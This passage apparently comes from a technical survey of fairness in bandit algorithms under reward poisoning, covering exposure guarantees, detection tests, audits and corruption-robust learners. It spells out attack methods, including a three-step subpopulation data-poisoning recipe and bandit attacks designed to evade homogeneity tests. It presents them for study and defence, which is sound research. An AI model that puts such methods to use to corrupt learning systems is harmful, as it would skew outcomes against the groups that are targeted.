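An operator can also promise every arm a minimum amount of exposure, whatever its merit. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, require that after every round t,

$$\lfloor r_i t \rfloor - N_{i,t} \le \alpha$$

where r_i is the share promised to arm i, N_{i,t} is the number of times the learner has chosen it, and α is the shortfall that the operator tolerates. They proved that a simple wrapper, which takes over when an arm falls too far behind, can enforce this guarantee around any bandit algorithm.

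Under this rule, the covert attack may count as fair. Creator A still gets the 39,200 views from viewers who prefer A, which is 40% of the remaining rounds and well above the promised 5%. Even without contexts, the rule would allow a 95-to-5 split between identical arms.

A minimum share still limits what false data can do. An attacker with budget C can move the average of an arm with N observations by at most C/N. An arm that gets at least 5% of 100,000 rounds has at least 5,000 observations, so a budget of 200 can move its average by at most 200/5,000 = 0.04, whether the attacker uses the budget at the start or spreads it over the run. The protection is weaker early on. After 2,000 rounds the same arm may have only 100 observations, and the same budget could then move its average by 2.

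The learner must also use the new observations, which Zhang and Wang's linear algorithm would not do because its screen is fixed. A small shift can still separate two tied arms if the learner favors the one with the higher recorded average. To treat them equally, the learner must ignore a gap of 0.04.

The guarantee is weaker when it applies only on average over contexts. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, require in each round that

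$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} q(j)\,p_t^j(i) \ge v$$

where q(j) is the probability of context j, p_t^j(i) is the chance of choosing arm i in that context, and v is the minimum. In one of their simulations, two contexts were equally common and each arm was better in one of them. The learner came to choose the better arm almost every time in each context. Each arm had about half the rounds overall, which satisfied the rule at every level tested, yet almost none in the context where it was worse.

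The same thing can happen to A. A 40% share overall satisfies the rule for any v up to 0.4, even if A gets no views from indifferent viewers. A's thousands of genuine results then come from other people, and those results don't correct the false record. Zhang and Wang note more generally that minimum-exposure rules can miss unfair treatment in rare contexts.

A minimum within each context would close this gap. With 5% of the 19,600 indifferent views, A would gain 980 genuine observations. With the 200 early ones, these would reduce the effect of the 60 false results from 0.30 to 60/1,180, or about 0.05. When contexts are continuous, most exact contexts never recur, so the operator would have to guarantee a minimum probability in every context.

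Chen and colleagues' own learner chooses A more often than their rule requires. Like Exp3, it never drops an arm. It adds up each arm's estimated losses in a context and chooses the arm less often as the total rises. An unfinished view counts as a loss of 1, and the learner divides each observed loss by the chance it had of choosing that arm. At a 50% chance, the 60 false results therefore add about 120 to A's total. With three kinds of viewers and a horizon of 100,000, that lowers A's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 40%.

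The difference persists throughout the run because equally good arms add equal losses on average. But chance alone could move it by about 200, so the tampering is hard to distinguish from bad luck. At longer horizons the learner reacts less to each loss, and the same tampering has a smaller effect.

*Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) combines the two approaches. The learner gives each group of arms a minimum share of exposure and divides exposure within the group by merit. If A and B belonged to the same group, checking the group's minimum would not show that B had taken A's views, but checking the merit requirement would.

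### Comparing candidates within their own group

Rewards are sometimes not comparable between arms. A university choosing among researchers from different disciplines would learn little by comparing their citation counts directly. For such cases, Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, compare each candidate with others from the same group. In their basic model, each arm is a group and presents one new candidate per round. A policy is fair if the candidate it chooses, from group a*, satisfies

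$$F_{a^*}(\langle \mu^*, X_{t,a^*}\rangle) \ge F_a(\langle \mu^*, X_{t,a}\rangle) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

The vector X describes a candidate, ⟨μ*, X⟩ is the candidate's true average reward, and F_a(r) is the proportion of group a with rewards of at most r. A historian who is better than 90% of historians therefore ranks above a chemist who is better than 80% of chemists, whatever their citation counts.

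Rewards vary continuously in this model, so two candidates have the same rank with probability zero, and the covert attack has no tied region to exploit. Excluding a whole group would still be unfair. With two groups, the excluded one would have the higher-ranked candidate in half of all rounds.

An attacker also has trouble causing such an exclusion, because of how Grazzi and colleagues' learner works:

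1. It uses rewards from the older half of the rounds to estimate how a candidate's description translates into reward.
2. It applies this estimate to the more recent candidates from every group, including those it did not choose.
3. It ranks each new candidate against recent candidates from the same group and picks the highest rank.

Each group's candidate is equally likely to rank highest, whatever the estimate in step 1. With K groups, each group therefore has a 1/K chance of being picked in every round, averaged over all possible histories. False rewards cannot change these average shares, because the argument does not assume that rewards are honest. They can make the learner pick the wrong people within each group, but early false rewards carry less weight as the data grow.

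The guarantee is looser for a particular history without tampering. With two groups and δ = 0.05, the formula in Grazzi and colleagues guarantees, with a probability of nearly 99%, that each group has at least a 25% chance of being selected after about 5,000 rounds.

They also simulated hiring with US census data, using estimated income as the reward and drawing ten candidates per round from the six largest ethnic groups. Their learner chose about the same percentage of candidates from each group. Two algorithms that maximised reward chose smaller percentages from four of the six.

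| Rule | Is excluding a tied arm unfair? | Does early tampering last? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform merit-based fairness (Zhang and Wang) | Yes | Yes, in their unprotected algorithms |
| Exposure proportional to merit (*Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*) | Yes | It fades, but very slowly if merit rises steeply with reward |
| Calibrated fairness (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, though equal averages need not mean equal shares | It fades as long as the arm sometimes wins the simulated comparison |
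| Minimum share of rounds (Patil and colleagues) | Only if the arm falls below its overall minimum | It can, if the minimum is met with other viewers |
| Minimum share averaged over contexts (Chen and colleagues) | Only if the average falls below the minimum | A modest imbalance can, in their learner |
| Group meritocratic fairness (Grazzi and colleagues) | Exact ties do not arise, but excluding a group is unfair | Groups keep their average shares, and errors within groups fade |

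### When the reward itself is biased

All the rules that refer to merit measure it by the true average reward, but this average may itself reflect prejudice. If some viewers skip a creator's videos because of the creator's accent, that creator's finish rate really is lower. Uniform merit-based fairness then lets the platform withhold every view from the creator, and the usual formula shows no regret.

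Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, separate the two parts of such a reward. If P₁ is the group that faces the bias, the learner observes

$$r_{i,t} = \beta_i \cdot x_{i,t} + \mathbf{1}[i \in P_1]\,\psi \cdot x_{i,t} + \text{noise}$$

The first term is the true reward, and the second is a distortion that applies only to members of P₁. This distortion enters the equation as an attacker's change would, but nobody has to plan it and no budget limits it. In the loan example, a lender sees the down payment, a biased signal, soon after granting a loan, but learns only years later whether the borrower repays. Regret measured by down payments can stay low while regret measured by repayment keeps growing.

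Their simulations support the objection. As the bias grew, both an ordinary algorithm and the merit-based fair algorithm of Joseph and colleagues chose arms from the affected group less often. Schumann and colleagues' learner estimates the average reward of each group and uses the difference to correct the affected group's estimates. When five of ten arms belonged to that group, the learner chose them in about half of the rounds after it finished exploring. It reached a similar balance on data about household income in the Philippines and criminal risk scores in the United States. Schumann and colleagues could not calculate the true regret in those cases because the data contain no unbiased reward.

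The correction depends on both groups having the same true average, which cannot be confirmed from biased rewards alone. With more than two groups, the user has to supply the common average.

It also gives an attacker something new to exploit. Suppose the affected group has five arms with equally many observations, and an attacker lowers one arm's results by 0.3. The group's average falls by 0.06, so the learner raises the estimates of all five arms by 0.06. The attacked arm recovers only a fifth of its loss, while the other four, one of which may belong to the attacker, end up with higher estimates than before.

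### Poisoned classifiers and graph models

Classifiers are open to a similar kind of attack. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters examples in the data from which a model learns. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attackers who want a classifier to fail on one subgroup and work normally for everyone else. They measured success by two quantities:

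$$\text{target damage} = P(\tilde f(x) \ne y \mid x \in S) - P(f(x) \ne y \mid x \in S)$$

$$\text{collateral damage} = P(\tilde f(x) \ne y \mid x \notin S) - P(f(x) \ne y \mid x \notin S)$$

Here S is the subgroup, y is the correct label, f is the classifier trained without the poisoned examples, and f̃ is the classifier trained with them. The attacker wants high target damage and low collateral damage.

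The attacker cannot change genuine examples or see the training set, but can add examples to it. Their access is therefore closer to that of someone with fake accounts than to that of an insider. The basic attack has three steps:

1. The attacker takes a separate sample of similar data and divides it into subgroups, either by known features or by clustering examples that a neural network represents in similar ways.
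2. The attacker chooses a subgroup, preferably one that the model can separate from the rest.
3. The attacker copies examples from that subgroup, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the data that the developer will collect.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 126 poisoned examples produced an error rate of 74% in one subgroup, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. The clean training set had 25,000 images, so the attacker added about 0.5%. On UTKFace, a set of photographs of faces, 29 poisoned examples raised the error in one subgroup by 50%.

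These results are for especially vulnerable subgroups. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with subgroups defined by education, race and gender. Without poisoning, the model was right 83.7% of the time. When the attacker added as many poisoned examples as the subgroup had genuine ones, error rose by 46.7 percentage points in the worst-hit subgroup but by only 14.8 points across the ten worst. With twice as many poisoned examples, error in the worst-hit subgroup rose by only 25 points. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that subgroups in the same dataset also differed widely in vulnerability to stronger attacks.

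Other attackers aim at a fairness measure directly. *Deceptive Fairness Attacks on Graphs via Meta Learning* (Kang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn from networks, such as links between users. It treats the attack as two nested optimisation problems. The developer solves the inner one by training a model on the altered network, and the attacker solves the outer one by looking for the alterations that make the trained model most biased. The attacker can target *statistical parity*, which compares how often a model gives a favourable prediction to different groups, or *individual fairness*, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

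*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related method, G-FairAttack, and tests its effects on fairness and accuracy. According to the survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024), the method undermines fairness between groups without noticeably reducing the model's usefulness.

In all these attacks, an average hides what happens to a small group. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the data and its error rises by 74 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.74 points. A developer who calculated accuracy for that subgroup alone would see the damage. Even a subgroup check would not detect the covert bandit attack, because the indifferent viewers' average reward also stays the same.

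A bandit's choices also determine which data it collects next. Suppose a developer retrains the poisoned image classifier on ten times as many genuine, correctly labeled photographs, and the attacker adds nothing more. The 126 false examples then make up about 0.05% of the data, and the subgroup gains many new correct examples. But a bandit that has dropped A collects no new results for A from indifferent viewers. After ten times as many rounds, it still has the same 200 results, of which 60 are false.

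Some classifiers have the same problem because their predictions determine which outcomes anyone observes. A lender that rejects every applicant from a subgroup never learns which of them would have repaid, so retraining the classifier on the lender's own loans adds no evidence that could correct the mistake.

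## Can an operator detect an attack that barely changes reward?

An operator looking for a covert attack has the lender's problem: the learner has stopped collecting the results that would expose the mistake.

### What the operator can observe

The operator's logs contain each round's context, the chosen arm and the recorded reward. The operator also knows the selection probabilities, because its own program calculates them. It does not know any arm's merit or which rewards an attacker has changed. Regret depends on the arms' true average rewards, so the operator can only estimate it, using rewards that an attacker may have falsified.

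An operator can therefore establish that the algorithm always shows the indifferent viewers creator B and never creator A. Whether that is unfair depends on whether B is really better, which the operator cannot observe.

Zhang and Wang warn that monitoring reward or regret alone may not reveal lasting distortions in exposure. In the example with A and B, a chart of rewards would make the exclusion look like a success. During the first 2,000 rounds, the indifferent viewers watched about 200 videos from each creator. The tampered logs record 40 of A's and 100 of B's as finished, so the group's recorded finish rate is 140/400, or 35%. Once the learner drops A, the recorded rate rises to 50%, which was the true rate all along.

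The early dip would reveal the attack to an operator who knew the group's normal rate. At a true rate of 50%, 400 views should produce about 200 finished videos, with a standard deviation of 10, so a count of 140 is six standard deviations too low. But a new platform has no such baseline, and if A is a new creator, the operator may conclude that A's videos are poor.

An *exposure audit* checks whether differences in exposure match differences in merit. Suppose an auditor finds that A gets no views from this group and looks up the learner's estimates, which are 20% for A and 50% for B. The difference is more than six times its standard error, so the auditor approves the exclusion. The audit misses the attack because it relies on estimates corrupted by the 60 false records.

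The auditor could allow for tampering by widening the usual margin for sampling error. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) adds a term of the form C/m, the most that a budget of C can move the average of m results. With a budget of 60 and 200 results, the allowance is 0.3, so A's true rate could be 50% and the estimates no longer justify the exclusion. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) argues more generally that a modified version of Exp3 can support valid statistical inference from corrupted feedback. However, an allowance of C/m requires a believable cap on the attacker's budget, and a generous cap would also cast doubt on many correct exclusions.

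A destructive attack is easier to detect if the operator chooses arms at random for a small share of viewers and compares the results with the learner's. In the earlier example where arm 1 earns x and arm 2 earns 0, the attacked learner would earn no more than random choice. A covert attack doesn't reduce the learner's lead over random choice, because in the tied group every choice earns the same.

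### Testing whether an arm's rewards have changed

Tampering may also leave traces in the rewards themselves. If there are no contexts and nobody interferes, all of an arm's rewards come from one distribution. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed checking this with a *test of homogeneity*, which asks whether a series of results could plausibly have a single source. After each trial of an arm, the learner calculates the arm's average so far and puts an interval around it that extends

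$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}}$$

on either side. Here n is the arm's number of trials, N is the number of arms, σ measures the noise and δ is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts. The learner raises an alarm if no single value lies inside all of an arm's intervals. Without an attack, every arm's true average lies inside all of its intervals with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most δ.

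In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test was very likely to detect the attack that Jun and colleagues designed against UCB. That attack lowers each reward from a rival arm by however much is needed at that point, so the rewards no longer look like draws from one distribution.

An attacker who knows about the test can adapt to it. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that lowers most rivals' rewards by a constant amount from the first trial. This doesn't change the differences between an arm's successive averages, so the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than it would be without an attack.

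The arm that the learner tries first is harder to suppress, because the attacker leaves its first reward unchanged and then has to stay consistent with it. Against UCB and ε-greedy, an attack that escapes the test almost certainly fails if that first reward exceeds the target arm's true average by more than β(1). If the reward exceeds the average by less than β(1), or falls below it, the adapted attack succeeds with high probability while changing rewards by a total of order log T. A learner can also be constructed against which a hidden attack almost always succeeds.

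Those results assume rewards without upper or lower limits. On a video platform with two arms, rewards of 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 1.56. No reward can exceed the target arm's average by that much, so the condition under which the test protects the learner never holds. The attack isn't guaranteed to succeed either, because the adapted version may require rewards below 0.

### Why the test misses the covert attack

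With contexts, the test can raise an alarm when nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose viewers who prefer A finish 70% of A's videos and viewers who prefer B finish 30% of them. In the first epoch, A's videos go to everyone, and their average finish rate is 50%. Later the learner stops showing A to viewers who prefer B, and the average for new views rises to about 66%. A test that pools all of A's results would eventually flag this as an attack, so the operator has to test each group of similar viewers separately.

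The test cannot detect the attack within the indifferent group. The attacker lowers A's results by the same average amount throughout the first epoch, as in the attack Wang and colleagues designed to escape the test. When the tampering stops, A's rewards would normally jump, but A has no later results from this group to show the jump.

Even a careless attacker would escape detection. Suppose 60 of A's first 120 views in the group are finished, and the attacker changes all 60 to unfinished, then leaves the next 80 views alone. A's average rises from 0% after 120 views to 20% after 200. The intervals extend about 25 and 20 percentage points on either side of those averages, so they still overlap.

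Zhang and Wang's general construction may leave a faint trace. On the outer slopes of the dip in arm i's rewards, the reduction is too small for the learner to drop the arm. The learner therefore keeps collecting genuine results there, which are slightly better than the early, lowered ones. This improvement is at most about as large as the gap the learner tolerates, roughly 0.16 in the example. The slopes don't exist if the indifferent viewers form a separate group and the attacker lowers A's results equally for all of them.

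### Forcing the learner to try excluded arms

The same obstacle arises when rewards change without an attack. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that UCB may miss an improvement in a weak arm because it tries such arms too rarely. The usual remedy is *forced exploration*, in which the learner sets aside some rounds for arms it would not otherwise choose. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) notes that setting aside too many rounds can cause linear regret, while setting aside too few makes changes hard to detect.

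*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version that can be added to any suitable bandit algorithm. It regularly plays each arm in a fixed set and keeps a separate history for every combination of context and arm. One of its detectors tries every way of splitting a history in two and measures how much better the data fit an average for each part than a single average for the whole. After an alarm, the method clears the histories and restarts the learner.

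Suppose the platform forces 5% of its rounds, split equally between A and B. Indifferent viewers make up a fifth of the audience, so they see a forced video from A about once in 200 rounds. A single planned comparison between the 200 old results and the new ones needs about 35 new views to detect a rise from 20% to 50% with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting those views would take about 7,000 rounds.

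The test by Wang and colleagues would need about 1,700 new views, partly because its running averages still include the 200 old results. The forced rounds would supply only about 490 of those views by the end of the run.

In simulations, *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) found that forced exploration reduced regret over long horizons but might be unnecessary over moderate ones. This doesn't apply to a learner that drops arms permanently, because it gets no new results from those arms unless the operator forces it to try them.

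An alarm would not prove tampering, since A may have started making better videos. The cause matters less for fairness than whether A is now worse than B.

### How many fresh trials a re-test needs

To find that out, the operator can show A and B to indifferent viewers at random again, with equal chances. The number of trials per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the difference that the operator wants to detect. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 1.28 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of size Δ, at 90%. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, this gives about 525 trials per arm. The platform needs 1,050 indifferent viewers, who arrive within about 5,250 rounds.

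If A's fresh results are significantly worse than B's, the exclusion stands. Otherwise the learner should treat the two equally. A creator who is truly tied has a 2.5% chance of losing the re-test by bad luck. One who trails by 0.1 has a 10% chance of escaping exclusion, and one who trails by 0.05 has more than a 60% chance, though showing that creator's videos reduces reward only slightly.

The re-test is fair whichever creator is better, because both have the same chance of being shown. If they are truly tied, it also doesn't reduce reward. If A really trails by 0.1, the 525 trials produce about 53 fewer finished videos.

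The numbers grow quickly when the operator must check many regions of contexts. With 1,000 regions, some tied arms would lose their re-tests by chance at the 5% significance level, so the operator needs a stricter one. The level in the table for 1,000 regions is 5% divided by 1,000, which keeps the chance of even one such mistake below 5%.

| Difference to detect | Trials per arm, one region | Trials per arm in each of 1,000 regions | Total trials of excluded arms, 1,000 regions |
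|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 525 | 1,425 | 1.4 million |
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 5,700 | 5.7 million |
| 0.01 | 52,500 | 142,000 | 142 million |

Zhang and Wang's smooth-reward algorithm decides within far smaller regions than these. With two context variables, β = 5 and 100,000 rounds, its grid has nearly two million cells, or about 20 for every viewer in the run. An operator therefore has to combine cells, which can hide an attack. Suppose the operator combines ten equally large groups from which the learner has excluded A. If A trails by 0.3 in nine of them and ties in the tenth, it trails by 0.27 overall, and all ten exclusions pass the re-test, including the one where A ties.

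Re-testing a random sample of regions takes fewer trials than re-testing all of them. A sample of 60 regions takes 31,500 trials of excluded arms. If 5% of the exclusions are wrong because the arms are tied, that sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong exclusion. If only one exclusion in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6%.

### When the attacker can reach the audit

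An attacker who is still active can falsify the fresh trials too. Changing about 53 of A's 525 results lowers A's average result by 0.1, which is enough to give the re-test a 90% chance of upholding the exclusion. But the attacker has to do this again at every re-test. If the operator re-tests at regular intervals, the total number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the run, so a polylogarithmic budget is no longer enough to keep A out.

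An insider might make those 53 changes directly in the audit data. Switching to older logs would not solve the problem. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies an attacker who adds false records to a stored log before the learner starts. Every false reward lies within the permitted range, so a check for impossible values would miss them.

The operator needs some results that the attacker cannot change. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, let the learner request a *verified* reward in any round, obtained through a secure channel or an audit. For bandits without contexts, on the order of log T verified rewards are enough to restore regret of order log T, however much the attacker changes the other rewards. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve regret of that order with a lower order of verified rewards.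 Shi found that the number needed also grows as the inverse square of the smallest gap between the best arm and any other.

Both results concern regret, and a learner can have low regret without treating tied arms equally. To protect A, the operator would have to verify the re-test results from the indifferent group, for instance by recording them in a separate system that the insider can't access.

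An operator with an independent copy of the records may be able to discover the tampering without a re-test. In the original attack, 60 of A's 200 results in the group are false, so comparing a random ten of the 200 with the copy would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one false result. An auditor who didn't know which group to examine would have to compare about 5,000 records, drawn at random from all 100,000 rounds, for a 95% chance.

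Neither a secure channel nor a second copy helps against fake accounts. If the owner of a fake account deliberately stops A's video halfway, the record of an unfinished view is accurate, so the operator has to look for suspicious accounts. *IndirectAD* (2025), which studies attacks that promote items in recommender systems, suggests checking whether groups of new profiles share unusually similar combinations of items, and analysing the timing of their activity and the links between them. It did not test its attack against such defences. Zeng and colleagues left the risk of detection out of their model of fake data, and named anomaly detection and audits of individual arms as subjects for future work.

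## What does protection cost in reward?

Since an operator may never notice a covert attack, Zhang and Wang also designed versions of their two algorithms that stay fair without detecting an attack. The operator sets a corruption budget C in advance. The learner favours one arm over another only when no attacker with that budget could have produced the difference in their results. Until then it treats the arms equally, giving up reward in exchange for protection.

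Fairness alone is easy to protect. A program that always picks an arm uniformly at random ignores the rewards, so false rewards cannot make it unfair. But it never learns which arm is better, so its regret grows linearly. In the earlier example, where arm 1 earns x, arm 2 earns 0, and x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, its regret averages 0.25 per round. A protected algorithm is useful only if its regret is much lower.

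### Diluting the false rewards

If several arms survive its screen, the original linear algorithm compares them again using all the data so far. It chains together arms whose fitted rewards differ by at most a threshold ε_t, then picks at random from the group that contains the leader.

The protected version changes the length of exploration and the threshold:

$$|\mathcal{T}_0| = \lceil C_a \log T + \gamma C \rceil, \qquad \epsilon_t = C_b\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t}} + \kappa\,\frac{C}{t}$$

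The terms containing C are new, and C_a, C_b, γ and κ are constants that depend on the problem. The learner collects enough genuine rewards to dilute the false ones, then allows for whatever effect remains, without trying to identify or discard false rewards. In v1, Zhang and Wang contrast this with standard robust methods, which give uncertain observations less weight. They say this weighting often makes exposure systematically unfair.

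The proof that this restores fairness has three steps:

1. An attacker who changes an arm's rewards by a total of C can move its fitted values by at most a multiple of C/n, where n is the arm's number of results. Exploration is now long enough to keep this shift below h/8. Random noise adds less than another h/8 with high probability, so the total error stays below h/4, which is the accuracy that the original screen relies on.
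2. By assumption, each arm is clearly the best for some fixed share of viewers, and an accurate screen sends all of those viewers to it. Every arm's data therefore keep growing in proportion to t, and the attacker's effect on the fits shrinks as C/t.
3. The threshold ε_t is at least twice the largest error in any fitted value. If one arm leads another by more than ε_t, two errors of at most ε_t/2 cannot account for the whole lead, so the first arm really is better.

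Zhang and Wang show that, with K arms, these steps fail in a given round with probability at most 22K/T⁴. The algorithm is therefore fair over the whole run with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the same guarantee the original has without an attack. The destructive attack no longer works because exploration gets longer as C increases, so an attacker who tries to subtract a fixed amount from every early result of an arm runs out of budget before exploration ends.

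The table shows the threshold for C = 200 and T = 10,000 with both of its constants set to 1.

| Round | Noise term | Corruption term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.200 | 0.296 |
| 2,000 | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.168 |
| 4,300 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.050 |

The two terms are equal at round C²/log T, or about 4,300. Before then, the learner's caution comes mostly from possible tampering, and afterwards mostly from noise. With twice the budget, they would become equal four times as late, after the end of the run.

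### Why the regret is of order log² T + C

Zhang and Wang prove that the protected linear algorithm has regret of order (log T)² + C. Exploration contributes at most order log T + C, since each random choice loses a bounded amount. After that, the learner can choose a worse arm only when its reward is within a multiple of ε_t of the best. Such a choice loses at most order ε_t, and by the margin condition only a share of viewers of order ε_t have gaps that small. The expected loss per round is therefore of order ε_t², which is at most a multiple of

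$$\frac{\log T}{t} + \frac{C^2}{t^2}$$

Summed over all rounds, the first term gives (log T)². The second gives at most a term of order C, because the sum starts only after exploration, when t is at least of order C.

No fair algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret, even without an attacker. Suppose arm 1 earns x and arm 2 earns an unknown constant θ. After t rounds, the learner can estimate θ to within about 1/√t. An ordinary learner chooses the arm with the higher estimated reward, so it errs mainly for viewers with x within 1/√t of θ. It loses about 1/√t on a share of about 1/√t of viewers, which is 1/t per round and log T in total. A fair learner may be unfair with a probability of only about 1/T, so it needs near certainty before favouring either arm. It must keep choosing at random for every x within about √(log T / t) of θ, a range that Zhang and Wang call a confusion zone. Its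 loss is then about (log T)/t per round, or (log T)² in total. If the constants are 1, fairness raises regret over a million rounds from 14 to 191.

The C in the bound is also unavoidable. Suppose arm 1 always earns 0 and arm 2 earns either x or −x, with equal probability and no noise. For the first C rounds, the attacker cancels every reward from arm 2, changing each by at most 1. All recorded rewards are then 0, so the learner has no information about which arm suits which viewer. Whatever it does, it loses an average of 0.25 per round, or C/4 over the C rounds. Zhang and Wang count only some of the viewers and get C/16, which is of the same order. This argument does not depend on fairness, so it applies to every learner.

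A fair learner also loses reward when there is no attack. This follows from a variation on the argument that is not in the paper. Suppose arm 2's recorded rewards equal x. They may be genuine, or arm 2 may really earn −x while an attacker changes each of its rewards by 2x. A learner that chooses at random picks arm 2 half the time, so the attack would use about 0.5 units of the budget per round, and a budget of 200 would last about 400 rounds. During those rounds, favouring either arm would be unfair in one of the two cases. The learner therefore has to choose at random and loses about 100 in reward, whether or not an attacker has changed the rewards.

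### Protecting local estimates

The smooth-reward algorithm is harder to protect because it estimates each arm's reward only from nearby viewers. An attacker can concentrate the whole budget on one small neighbourhood, where there are few genuine results to offset the corrupted ones. To counter this, Zhang and Wang use longer epochs, wider neighbourhoods and a wider threshold for dropping arms.

Suppose an arm has N results in an epoch. Leaving out constants, a neighbourhood of radius H contains about N·H^d of them, so an attacker can shift the local estimate by C/(N·H^d). Widening the neighbourhood reduces this shift, but it also brings in viewers who are less alike, which adds an error of order H^β. The two errors are equal when H = (C/N)^{1/(β+d)}, so the protected algorithm uses

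$$H = \max\left\{N^{-\frac{1}{2\beta+d}},\ \left(\frac{C}{N}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta+d}}\right\}$$

With β = d = 2, N = 100,000 and C = 1,000, the original radius is 0.15. A neighbourhood of that radius contains about 2,150 results, and an attacker could shift the estimate by 0.46. The new radius is 0.32, which contains about 10,000 results and limits the shift to 0.1. The error from mixing unlike viewers rises from 0.02 to 0.1. To cover both errors, the threshold for dropping an arm gets an extra term of order (C/n)^{β/(β+d)}, where n is the epoch length.

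With the same β, d and C, the main term in the epoch length makes the first epoch 125 times as long as before, the second about 16 times and the third about twice as long. From the fourth epoch on, the schedule is unchanged. The algorithm is again fair with probability 1 − Õ(1/T) when T is large enough.

Protection adds an extra term to the original algorithm's regret bound. If αβ < d, this term is, up to logarithmic factors,

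$$C^{r}\,T^{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+d}$$

If αβ ≥ d, it is simply C.

The change at αβ = d depends on which epochs lose the most reward. In an epoch of n rounds, tampering can cause errors of order (C/n)^{β/(β+d)}. Under the margin condition, errors of size e lead to a loss of order e^{1+α} per round. The epoch's total loss is therefore of order C^r·n^{1−r}, where r = β(1+α)/(β+d), which equals 1 when αβ = d. If r is below 1, this loss grows with the length of the epoch, so the last epochs lose the most and the horizon T enters the bound. If r is at least 1, the first epoch loses the most, and its length is about C.

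The table gives the original bound and the extra term for β = d = 2, C = 1,000 and a million rounds, with constants set to 1.

| α | Regret without an attacker | Extra term for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3,160 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 5,600 |
| 0.75 | 316 | 2,370 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

At α = 0.5, the extra term is about 5,600, whereas it would be 1,000 if it were simply C, as for linear rewards. It also grows with the horizon, reaching about 31,600 over a billion rounds for the same budget of 1,000, although that is far less per round. Small budgets add little in any of these cases. The extra term exceeds the ordinary regret only when C is above T^{β/(2β+d)}, which is 100 for these values of β and d and the original horizon T.

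Zhang and Wang prove that a fair learner cannot avoid this interaction between C and T. In their proof, arm 1 is slightly better in all but one of a set of small, separate regions of viewers, and the arms tie in the remaining one. The attacker raises arm 1's results in the tied region to match the others. A fair learner has to treat the arms equally in the tied region, and because it cannot identify that region, it has to choose at random in all of them. The attacker tampers with only one region, but the learner loses reward in all the others. With α = 0.5 and the other values in the table, there are about 5.6 regions if constants are 1, which accounts for the ratio between 5,600 and 1,000.

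For αβ ≥ d, a similar construction with two regions shows that a loss of order C is unavoidable. In both constructions arm 1 is never the worse arm, so a learner with no fairness rule could always choose it and lose nothing. The lower bounds for smooth rewards therefore measure the reward lost by being both fair and protected, whereas the C term in the linear bound applies to any learner. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors when αβ ≤ d. When αβ > d, they match only in the corruption term.

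### How large the constants are

All these orders leave out constants, and the constants decide whether anyone could use the algorithms. For the linear algorithm, the number of extra exploration rounds per unit of budget is

$$\gamma = \frac{64K^2 d r^2}{h\,\lambda^*\,\tilde{p}}$$

where r limits the size of the context variables and d counts them, including a constant term. Each arm must lead all the others by more than h for at least a share p̃ of viewers, and λ* measures how varied those viewers are. If their contexts are bunched together, λ* is small and the slope of the reward function is hard to estimate.

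Zhang and Wang give the values K = 2, d = 2, r = 1, h = 1/4, p̃ = 1/8 and λ* = 0.002 for the two-arm problem in which one arm earns x and the other earns θ, with θ between −1/2 and 1/2. With these values, the formula gives γ = 8,192,000, so the operator would have to choose at random for about 8.2 million rounds to protect against a single unit of tampering. On a million-round horizon, the algorithm would be fair, as the theorem promises, but only because it would choose at random for the entire run.

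The values come from a proof and must hold for every θ in the range, so they are pessimistic for most values of θ. At θ = 0, each arm leads by 1/4 for three-eighths of viewers, and λ* is about 0.033. That reduces γ to about 160,000, which is still far too long for most uses.

Most of what remains comes from the method of proof, which uses only results from viewers for whom an arm clearly leads, although random exploration supplies results from everyone. A direct calculation for θ = 0 gives a much smaller number. After N rounds of exploration, each arm has about N/2 results spread evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker does the most damage by spending the whole budget on viewers near one end, which shifts the fit there by about 8C/N. To keep this shift below h/8, or 1/32, the operator needs 256 rounds of exploration per unit of budget (N = 256C).

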